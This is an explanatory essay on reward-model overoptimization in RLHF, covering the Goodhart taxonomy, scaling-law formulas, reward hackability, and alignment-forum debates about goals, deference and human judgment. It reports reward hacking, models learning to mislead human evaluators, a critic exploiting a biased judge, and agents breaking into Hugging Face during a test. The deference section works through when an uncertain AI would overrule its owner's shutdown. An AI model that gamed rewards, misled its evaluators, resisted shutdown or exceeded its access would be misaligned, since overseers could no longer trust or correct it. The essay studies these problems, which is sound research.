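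Regressional failure makes a reward model too optimistic, but answers with higher scores can still be better on average. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the reward model adds independent normal noise with a variance of 0.25. Answers that score 3 points above average are then expected to be 3 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4 points better than average, and those that score 6 points above average are expected to be 4.8 points better. Picking the highest-scoring answer is therefore still the best choice. Garrabrant accordingly called this variant the most benign, and also the hardest to avoid. Extremal failure is more dangerous because quality can fall while the score keeps rising.

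The post became a preprint within three months. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant said that David Manheim had helped him write up the taxonomy. The collaboration seems to have begun in the comments on the post, where a reader proposed formalizing it and later reported that "we" had done so.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) cites the post as its starting point, along with another from LessWrong, Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart*. The paper adds simple formulas and divides most of the variants further. Extremal failure, for instance, can happen because a model learned too simple a rule from the cases it saw, or because the world works differently beyond some boundary.

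They also distinguish adversaries who already had other goals from those the incentive creates. Their example of the second is a story from colonial India, where the authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The robot that only appeared to grasp an object resembles the cobra breeders, because its training rewarded it for looking successful.

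The taxonomy had critics on the forum too. One writer thought any natural definition of Goodhart's law that included regressional failure would be very broad, and that the adversarial category was too broad to be much use. Gao and colleagues nevertheless used the regressional category to help explain the curves they measured.

### A model in place of the labelers

Earlier RLHF papers had already observed the problem in Atari, with frozen reward models, and in summarization, with a single curve. Fitting a formula requires many more measurements, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth.

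A policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers always labeled the answer with the higher gold-model score as the preferred one. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

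They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy, but a larger n still puts more pressure on the proxy.

The paper gives results for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters. The best of 10 answers, "A sponge", scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100, a muddled description of a tornado, scored 0.90 with the proxy but −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's.

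Results for single questions are noisy, as the researchers point out, and the curves become smooth only when averaged over many questions. But the pothole's score shows that the gold model is an imperfect substitute for a person, since most people would prefer the sponge.

### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm.

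They set the starting policy's average score to 0. The gold score R then followed one formula for best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − βd),

and another for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly the curve bends back down. Their values depend on the proxy and on the method of optimization. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty in the 2019 paper's formula.)

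For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n sampling is R = d − 0.2d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2.5, where the gold score peaks at 1.25. The KL divergence at that point is 6.25, which corresponds to an n of about 1,400.

| Answers per prompt (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
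| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The peak is so flat that 1,000 answers do almost exactly as well as 1,400. The score returns to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, so it can move much further from the starting point, and it needs a larger KL divergence to reach its peak. Setting the slope of its formula to zero gives log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the peak is at a d of about 4.5 and a KL divergence of about 20. The researchers don't expect this formula to hold near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

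Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, so it matters that they tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it using values of n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000, where it predicted the scores well.

Later work extended both results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train no separate reward model, when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, the true reward from best-of-n sampling changes direction at most once as n grows. A peak is common but not guaranteed, since the reward may instead never change direction, or may fall and then rise.

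### What the taxonomy explains

Gao and colleagues used the taxonomy to interpret the two coefficients. Regressional failure alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, so they measure it as the difference between the proxy's slope and α. They prove that, under assumptions like those in the earlier numerical example, regressional failure cannot make the gold score fall, so they attribute most of the fall, and most of β, to extremal failure.

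If the proxy score in the best-of-n example rises by 1.2 for each unit of d, it is 3 when the gold score peaks at 1.25. Regressional failure accounts for (1.2 − 1) × 2.5 = 0.5 of the 1.75 gap, and extremal failure accounts for 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.25.

This breakdown is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate either mechanism. Proxy scores were also harder to fit than gold scores, and a straight line fit them poorly. The researchers say that causal failure would look much like regressional failure in their data. They did not expect adversarial failure, because their models were too weak for it, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

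Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could improve for longer before their gold scores declined. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, so almost all the benefit of a larger proxy came from its smaller β. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

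A KL penalty did not improve the best gold score available at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although this may depend on the experimental settings.

More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

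The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests how much it helps to retrain the reward model on fresh labels. Suppose researchers retrain it for each of k rounds, and each round moves the policy a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same, one round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds together add

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the final score. It reduces the loss from extremal failure but does not change regressional failure. This supports the 2017 paper's remedy for Pong, if the new labels are correct.

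### Newer results on data and accuracy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed one. The paper models optimization as choosing among answers whose true quality varies randomly, using only noisy comparisons. In this model, the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence, where M is the number of comparisons.

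If data is the limiting factor, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about a quarter. The rule also suggests how far to optimize, because it implies that the KL divergence should grow only as fast as log M.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. For their smallest proxy, the logarithm of M fitted about as well as the square root of that logarithm, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Under either formula, buying more labels becomes an expensive way to prevent overoptimization.

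Gao and colleagues also guessed that two reward models with the same error on test comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, and they found weak evidence for this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives a reason to doubt it. The paper compares two kinds of AI judge for creative writing, one that reasons before choosing between stories and one that answers immediately. The judges that reasoned agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak score from the gold model.

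The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, the result makes good performance on held-out comparisons weaker evidence that a reward model can be trusted. Anthropic had used this check for its assistants.

### What Gao and colleagues cited

Garrabrant's taxonomy counts as cited, although Gao and colleagues cite the preprint and not his post. The paper's 56 references include one forum post, in which Ajeya Cotra argued on the Alignment Forum in 2022 that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to AI takeover. Gao and colleagues cite it for the possibility that misalignment will have catastrophic outcomes. They also cite one essay from a researcher's blog, by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, on classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's law.

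The list also includes the report on eliciting latent knowledge by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, cited as a Google document. It therefore falls outside the four classes here, although it counts as a forum post in InstructGPT's reference list.

More importantly for value learning, Gao and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which OpenAI's summarization papers and the InstructGPT paper did not cite. They cite it in their limitations section, for the "philosophically fraught" side of the mismatch between labels and what people intend.

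Gao, posting as leogao, also announced the paper on the forums in *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. He wrote that the terms of the formulas corresponded to parts of the "Goodhart Taxonomy", the title of Garrabrant's post.

### Can any proxy be safe to optimize?

A month before Gao and colleagues' paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examined when increasing a proxy reward can never reduce the true reward. It defines two reward functions as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

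In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms to clean, no increase in its reward can make the owner worse off. This is no longer true if the robot can choose at random. If it cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, it earns 0.6 points and the owner gets 0.6 points of value. If it cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen always, it earns only 0.5 points but the owner gets 1.5.

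Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. When all policies are available, including randomized ones, two reward functions that each prefer some policies to others are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order.

This result is relevant to the defense that RLHF papers were attempting only narrow value learning. Skalse and colleagues cite the 2018 Alignment Forum version of Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* for the distinction between specifying a task and encoding broad values. They argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broader values. If so, keeping the task narrow does not by itself make the reward safe to maximize.

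A proxy is hackable if some change in behavior would raise the proxy score while lowering the true one, but training may never find that change. The definition also counts behavior that is bad by the proxy but wonderful by the true standard, and the researchers joke that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call their definition arguably too strict and acknowledge that researchers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

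*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a looser requirement, that the proxy correlate with the true reward on an existing policy's behavior. This is closer to RLHF, where the reward model is first trained on judgments of a starting model's answers.

### The gap between labels and intentions

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they could not measure the mismatch between labels and human intentions. For example, if the gold model learned from InstructGPT's labelers to overrate hedging, more hedging would appear as an improvement on the curves.

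The paper gives the grasping robot as an example of labels that match only the appearance of what people want. In the forum announcement, leogao wrote that this mismatch "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the task of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. The paper's discussion of its limits contains no such estimate, so forum readers got a clearer idea of how much the experiment had left out.

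Researchers can measure part of this gap by choosing tasks with known answers and hiding those answers from the people who judge the model's work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports such an experiment. After RLHF, people's approval of a model's programs rose by 14.3%, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. People's error rate in judging them rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and most of the extra errors came from accepting incorrect programs as correct. Christiano had warned about mistakes that people already make, but in this experiment RLHF made people's judgments less accurate.

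Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, traced the whole curve against correct answers instead of a gold model. Their co-authors include Rohin Shah, who edited the 2018 essay series. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its solutions, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. As training continued, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct solutions fell, much as one would expect from Gao and colleagues' curves.

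The researchers then added a critic that argued against each solution, a simple form of the debate method that Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy held up as training continued, since researchers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

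The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward long arguments. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which kept the judge reliable but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real mistake.

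## Forum arguments that the papers left out

Four arguments that mattered to forum writers appear little or not at all in the RLHF papers published up to 2022. Shah questioned whether an advanced AI system must pursue goals at all, and writers at MIRI doubted that a system unsure of its goals would stay under human control. Neither question matters much for a model that summarizes Reddit posts, so it was reasonable to leave both out of the papers. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people's present judgments are the wrong target, and Wei Dai argued that human judgment may fail in unfamiliar situations. These two arguments apply in part even to narrow tasks, and by 2022 RLHF researchers needed an answer to Dai's.

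### Must a capable system pursue goals?

Many forum writers thought ambitious value learning was necessary because they expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to maximize a utility function. They relied on coherence arguments, which show that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit they prefer. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, and end up three cents poorer with the fruit they started with.

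People probably won't find such openings in an agent much smarter than they are. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Many forum writers concluded that even a slight error in this function could be catastrophic.

Shah replied in the second part of *Value Learning* that the theorem says almost nothing about what the agent will do. Take any policy, and write h for everything that has happened so far and a for the agent's next action. Now define

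U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Any policy maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to following the policy at each step and no more than 1 to any other action. So even a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function. Nobody can exploit the robot by offering trades, because it doesn't respond to them.

DeepMind's agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had used almost the same construction that November to prove that a reward function for the intended behavior exists. Shah's argument shows that this proves little, since a suitable reward function exists for twitching too. In a comment to Shah, one of the agenda's authors added the correction that the reward has to stay at zero after any departure from the policy, because otherwise an agent might depart once to collect more reward later.

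In Shah's view, the danger comes from goal-directed behavior. An agent that steers the world towards some outcome has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A utility function can also be slightly wrong in a harmless way, such as by approving of a history in which somebody stubs a toe. Shah granted that nobody would build a twitching robot, but that reflects what people choose to build, and they might also choose to build useful systems that are not goal-directed.

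*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that if treating a system as a maximizer helps predict it, the system probably has goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker version of the original claim. An inconsistent agent does worse by its own standards, so an agent that can change itself has a reason to become more consistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that consistency doesn't rule out any behavior, so Grace's argument also depends on what the agent cared about to begin with.

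Yudkowsky replied that if reinforcement learning grades an agent on later outcomes, it penalizes going in circles, so the trained agent will act as though it ranks outcomes consistently. His example is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. Another forum writer answered that this adds a missing step to the argument but does not show that the argument was complete without it. An explanation of why an AI would care about outcomes is still needed, and training on outcomes is a good one.

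That explanation applies only weakly to the language models in the RLHF papers. Their reward models scored a text as soon as the policy had written it, and the score did not depend on what happened afterwards. Training therefore gave a summarizer little incentive to influence later events, much less than it would give an agent whose reward depends on whether a long project succeeds. Shah later became more inclined to expect goal-directed systems, because deep reinforcement learning looked more likely to produce very capable AI than it had in 2018.

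The RLHF papers do not discuss Shah's argument, and did not need to. The researchers used reinforcement learning because it worked on the tasks at hand, and did not claim that intelligence requires a utility function. The question was more relevant to DeepMind's agenda, which proposed reward maximization for superhuman agents, but the agenda came out before Shah's post.

### Would an uncertain machine keep deferring?

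Reward uncertainty is another way to avoid writing down the right objective. In CIRL, the robot is uncertain about what reward it should maximize, so it has a reason to let people correct it.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth either +10 or −10 to its owner, and believes it is good with probability p. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. The robot could instead announce its plan and let the owner decide whether to switch it off, and being switched off is worth 0. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e) on average. The table assumes that the owner is wrong 5% of the time.

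| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of letting the owner decide |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

The robot does better by deferring only while it thinks itself more likely to be wrong than its owner.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this objection in general terms. People might tell an AI to accept shutdown because they know something about its true goal that it does not. But the AI would do even better to learn the goal by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, their wish to switch it off gives it no new information, so it has no reason to defer.

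Some defenders of reward uncertainty reply that overruling a shutdown is harmless if the AI has learned the right goal. A robot that is right 99% of the time serves its owner better by overruling a mistaken shutdown. But the AI may never have considered the right goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay about the dispute between MIRI and Berkeley's CHAI, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It is unsure which color that is, so it has a reason to study people's tastes. Learning about colors will not stop it if it never considered that people might not want the paperclips.

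The objection therefore leads back to the problem of wrong models. Christiano has argued that uncertainty does not remove the need for a method that would find the right values given unlimited data, and he thinks his essay on goal inference describes the hardest part. By his account, Stuart Russell, who leads the Berkeley center, agreed that this might be hard in the limit, but thought cognitive science could perhaps keep up with AI. People would then always have a model of themselves good enough for the AI systems of the time. The two disagree mainly about whether cognitive science can keep up, and no proof about deference can settle that.

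The RLHF papers do not mention Arbital's objection, and they had little need to, because their policies maximized one score and were not supposed to defer out of uncertainty. A model that writes a single reply also has no opportunity to resist shutdown. One forum critic has since argued that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later and far more capable assistant, seems to fit Arbital's assumptions but does not resist being replaced. This is evidence that the problem does not arise in every capable system, but it doesn't show what would happen if an AI actually maximized an uncertain utility function.

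Ignoring uncertainty was a drawback even on narrow tasks. The 2017 preference-learning paper trained several reward models and used their disagreements to choose which clips to ask about, but its policy maximized their average. Suppose three reward models score one summary 2, 2 and 2, and another 5, 5 and −1. The second summary has the higher average, but a cautious policy would choose the first, because the one low score may reflect a real flaw. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists several cautious methods, including policies that avoid situations the reward model has not seen. Such methods can limit how much a policy exploits errors on which the reward models disagree, but they don't help with a bias that every labeler shares, because all the models would learn it.

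### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to describe the objective that a safe and very powerful AI should have. The LessWrong Wiki article of the same name illustrates the central distinction, between a person's decision and their volition, with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and chooses box A, but you know it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not help him. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is the choice he would make if he knew where the diamond was.

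Yudkowsky applied this idea to everyone and extended it well beyond missing facts. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, then act on the wishes that converge. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* presents the proposal as an argument that programming an AI with what we think we desire would not be enough. Yudkowsky treated the details as provisional. He expected the text to be out of date within weeks, then added that this had happened in two days.

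Reflection and learning may change people too much. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract problem about a simulated board. If knowledge can change someone's interests that much, it is unclear why the extrapolated person's wishes should have authority over the actual person's life. People's wishes might also fail to converge. Christiano's early essays on amplification proposed a more precise definition of considered judgment, but they too left open whether it was the right one.

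A labeler can be in Fred's position on an ordinary task. Casper and colleagues give an example in which actions of type A are always worth 1, and the evaluator always sees this. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator notices their value only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks they are worth nothing. With full information, the evaluator would always prefer B, but here they prefer A in 60% of comparisons, so a reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula would score A about 0.4 higher than B.

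RLHF researchers had found practical ways to deal with missing facts like these, such as adding lines to the picture of the grasping robot and giving labelers critiques of summaries. These methods worked because the researchers already knew, or could find out, what the labelers were missing, and neither required a theory of human volition.

The papers either ignored the larger question of what people would want after reflection or left it open. This is reasonable when the task is summarizing a Reddit post, because people can judge whether a summary is accurate without knowing what humanity would converge on.

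The case is weaker for assistants that give advice, because users may like an answer that they would reject after thinking about it. The researchers could have studied this without solving Yudkowsky's problem. For a sample of comparisons, they could have given labelers the relevant facts and an extra hour, then counted how many changed their minds. This would have measured part of the gap between present and considered judgments, but missed changes that take years and errors that survive reflection.

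### When human judgment leaves familiar ground

More information and time help only if people use them well, and Dai doubted that people would in sufficiently strange circumstances. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on the subject, quotes a description of a person as "a really badly designed AI", confused about its own values and safe only in that it has passed tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

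Dai notes in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that machine learning systems often make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses. Even an AI that is trying to help might therefore corrupt its users' values by accident, perhaps with an unfamiliar moral argument that is persuasive but mistaken. The other problem in the title is how to protect people from AIs that corrupt their values on purpose.

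Dai's problem differs from the distributional shift that Shah mentions in *What is ambitious value learning?* Shah notes that a learned utility function may become invalid in new situations, but sets this concern aside by assuming unlimited data. Dai's problem would remain even then. Researchers could put a simulated person in every possible situation, but the person's own values might break down in some of them, and the data would include the resulting behavior.

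RLHF can create unfamiliar situations without changing the task, because training a policy amounts to searching for text that labelers would rate highly. Suppose one reply in 10,000 exploits a blind spot and gets a better rating than any honest reply. Labelers comparing two replies at a time would see such a reply about once in 5,000 comparisons. Now suppose a reward model has learned to rate replies exactly as the labelers would, and is used to select the best of 10,000. The chance that at least one of those replies exploits the blind spot is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, and if one does, it will be selected. Gao and colleagues sampled more than 10,000 replies per prompt.

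Testing how well labelers judge ordinary replies would be weak evidence of how well they judge a trained policy's replies. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports an experiment in which people judged a model's output less accurately after the model was trained with RLHF, which supports Dai's claim about judgment. The experiment did not test whether AI systems also change what people value, because participants were only trying to tell whether a program was correct.

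Dai's posts came out in late 2018, too late for DeepMind's agenda to cite. When Dai raised the problem in the forum discussion of the agenda, Leike called it out of scope. That was reasonable for Atari games and other tasks that researchers could score independently.

By 2022 that reason no longer justified leaving the problem out. Bai and colleagues kept retraining Anthropic's assistant, so crowdworkers were judging replies from policies already optimized to please people like them. The researchers warned about subtle errors, which restates part of Dai's argument, but they did not discuss whether the crowdworkers' judgment was getting worse as the policy improved. They could have tested this by including questions with known answers in every round.

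Forum writers also gave the argument little attention. The AI Alignment Forum's index of posts on the subject, *Human-AI Safety*, is a stub, and the first four posts it lists are by Dai.

### How the arguments returned

Casper and colleagues brought many of these concerns together in 2023. Their survey has 32 authors, including David Krueger, who co-wrote DeepMind's agenda, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who proposed CIRL. None listed OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind as an affiliation. They describe 23 problems with RLHF and classify ten as fundamental, meaning that solving them would require a method that is no longer RLHF.

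Of their roughly 270 references, two are posts on the Alignment Forum and three are essays about alignment on blogs.

| Source | Where it appeared | What Casper and colleagues cite it for |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | Christiano's blog | A system may meet situations in use that differ from those in training |
| Turner, 2021 | Alignment Forum | Reinforcement learning agents have an incentive to seek power |
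| Cotra, 2021 | The blog *Cold Takes* | A model may pander to its evaluators' biases |
| Steinhardt, 2023 | Steinhardt's blog | RLHF rewards misleading behavior when it fools people |
| Christiano, 2023 | Alignment Forum | RLHF was meant as a "basic solution" before work on harder problems |

Casper and colleagues' reference list contains nothing by Yudkowsky or Dai, and none of Shah's 2018 posts. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, but only as one of three references for the claim that modeling human irrationality can make learning rewards difficult, which is much weaker than what the proof shows. They also write that people's systematic failures in judging superhuman systems will be very hard to model. This restates the argument of Christiano's essay on goal inference, which they do not cite.

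Of these arguments, Dai's point about judgment reappeared most clearly. The survey classifies models' ability to mislead their evaluators as a fundamental problem, because human fallibility cannot be fully overcome when a policy is trained to win approval. It treats some simpler mistakes as tractable because better working conditions and checks can reduce them. The distinction is useful, but the survey gives much less attention to whether AI could corrupt what people value.

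On goals, Casper and colleagues list power-seeking by optimal agents as another fundamental problem. They suggest that a question-answering model might have an incentive to steer people away from difficult topics. Shah's argument applies here, because a result about optimal agents matters only if training produces something close to one. Casper and colleagues do not raise this point, though they question whether any reward function can represent a person's values. They recommend studying RLHF as an assistance game, a framework that includes CIRL, and asking how different patterns of human error would affect it. They do not mention Arbital's objection that deference might end.

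*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), by Nathan Lambert, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick, traces RLHF's assumptions to economics, decision theory and control theory. The three researchers argue that costs, rewards and preferences are different things, and that RLHF too easily treats them as one. Shah had raised a related doubt on the forum when he distinguished having a utility function from having goals.

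*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges the assumptions more directly. It sets out four theses of a "preferentist" approach to alignment, borrowing the term from the philosophy of welfare. Two of them are that people's behavior is well modeled as roughly maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, and that rational agency means maximizing expected utility. The paper rejects the idea that preferences are basic. It proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected would agree on.

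This would avoid working out what each person would want after ideal reflection, and it does not require the AI to maximize anyone's utility. Judges would still be unreliable, however. Even if people agree that an assistant should be honest, somebody has to recognize when it is not, and a well-chosen standard does not make a convincing falsehood easier to detect.

In 2026 researchers were still studying unreliable judges, now in schemes meant to help those judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* examines the problem in debate. Kenton and colleagues could detect their AI judge's bias because their mathematics problems had known answers. There are no known answers to check against in Dai's harder case, where an AI changes the values people use to judge it.

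## The reference lists compared, and why the gap arose

RLHF researchers seldom cited forum writing between 2017 and 2022, even when they used ideas that began there. Nine of the thirteen papers below have full reference counts, which total about 660. Four of these references are forum posts and two are alignment essays on researchers' blogs, together less than 1% of the total.

| Paper | References | Forum posts | Alignment essays on personal sites | Papers developing forum ideas that it cites (selected) |
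|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 39 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Not counted | 0 | 1 | – |
| Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018 | Not counted | 0 | 0 | – |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | 57 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | About 185 | 2 | 1 | Armstrong and Mindermann's proof |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 48 | 0 | 0 | Amplification, debate |
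| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 73 | 0 | 0 | Amplification |
| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | Not counted | 0 | 0 | Amplification, debate |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | 48 | 0 | 0 | Amplification, debate, *Corrigibility* |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 90 | 1 | 0 | Amplification, debate, *Corrigibility* |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 63 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | Not counted | At least 4 | 0 | Amplification, debate |
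| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | 56 | 1 | 1 | Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the Goodhart preprint |

Only four of the papers cite forum posts, and three of those date from 2022. The fourth, DeepMind's agenda, is earlier, but it also has by far the longest reference list. Forum posts and blog essays make up 1.6% of its references, compared with 3.6% of those in Gao and colleagues' paper.

All three OpenAI papers from 2022 cite Christiano, Cotra and Xu's report on eliciting latent knowledge, although Gao and colleagues link to it as a Google document. By then, OpenAI's researchers were evidently willing to cite forum work that had never been a conventional paper.

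A second table sorts the main arguments by how the papers dealt with them. Papers missing from a row generally left the argument out or were published too early to include it.

| Argument | Published form | Cited by | Restated, at least in part, by | Set aside by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling mistakes from desires requires a model of human error | Blog essay, later a forum post | None | Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei; Ibarz; Ziegler; Stiennon; Bai; Saunders | Askell; Ouyang |
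| Behavior alone does not reveal preferences | Forum post, then a conference paper | Leike; Gao | Leike, on interpreting feedback | None |
| People can supervise work beyond their ability if machines help them | Blog essays, then preprints | Ziegler; Stiennon; Wu; Askell; Ouyang; Saunders | Irving; Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei | None |
| A measure can fail as a target in four ways | Forum post, then a preprint | Gao | None | None |
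| Human judgment may fail in unfamiliar situations | Forum posts | None | Bai | None |
| An AI should act on what people would want if they knew more | Report from an alignment organization | Leike, for history only | None | Leike; Askell; Ouyang |
| A capable system need not pursue goals | Forum posts | None | None | None |
| A machine unsure of its goals may stop deferring to people | Arbital page | None | None | None |

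RLHF researchers cited all three of the arguments that somebody had turned into a paper, and none of the four that remained posts, essays or web pages. Yudkowsky's report is an intermediate case because Leike and colleagues cited it but did not discuss its proposal.

Publishing a forum argument as a paper did not ensure that RLHF papers would cite it. The papers led by Leike and Gao cited Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, but those led by Ibarz, Ziegler, Stiennon, Askell, Ouyang and Bai did not. Amplification was cited much more often, probably because it is a method. Researchers who admitted that people cannot judge some tasks could point to amplification as a possible remedy, whereas citing the proof would only have made the admission more serious. Forum writers also presumably chose to write up the ideas they expected machine learning researchers to find useful, which complicates the comparison.

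Researchers are no longer reluctant to cite forum posts, but they still prefer to cite papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites several posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, including a "shortform" entry, which is a brief note. It still cites the 2018 preprints for amplification and the Goodhart taxonomy.

### Evidence from larger samples

Thirteen papers is a small sample, and the same people wrote many of them. Smart and colleagues took a larger sample of the research that followed. They started with four of these papers (the 2017 preference-learning paper, InstructGPT and Anthropic's two papers on assistants) and searched for papers that cited them and were about value alignment, from 2016 to 2024. They found 576, sorted them by citation count, discarded those that used the term only in passing and kept 94. Two people read each paper and answered thirteen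 questions about how it treated values.

By one count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. Another 9% based values on principles. Only about one paper in ten specified whose values it referred to, so InstructGPT's frank description of its labelers was unusual.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Smart and colleagues report about 85% agreement between readers overall, but the rates in their table average about 70%. On whether a paper defines values, readers agreed 75% of the time, which is only modestly better than chance, since two people who answered "no" at random 79% of the time would agree on 67% of papers. The broad finding probably still holds, because if 79% of all answers were "no" and the readers disagreed on a quarter of the papers, both answered "no" for about two thirds.

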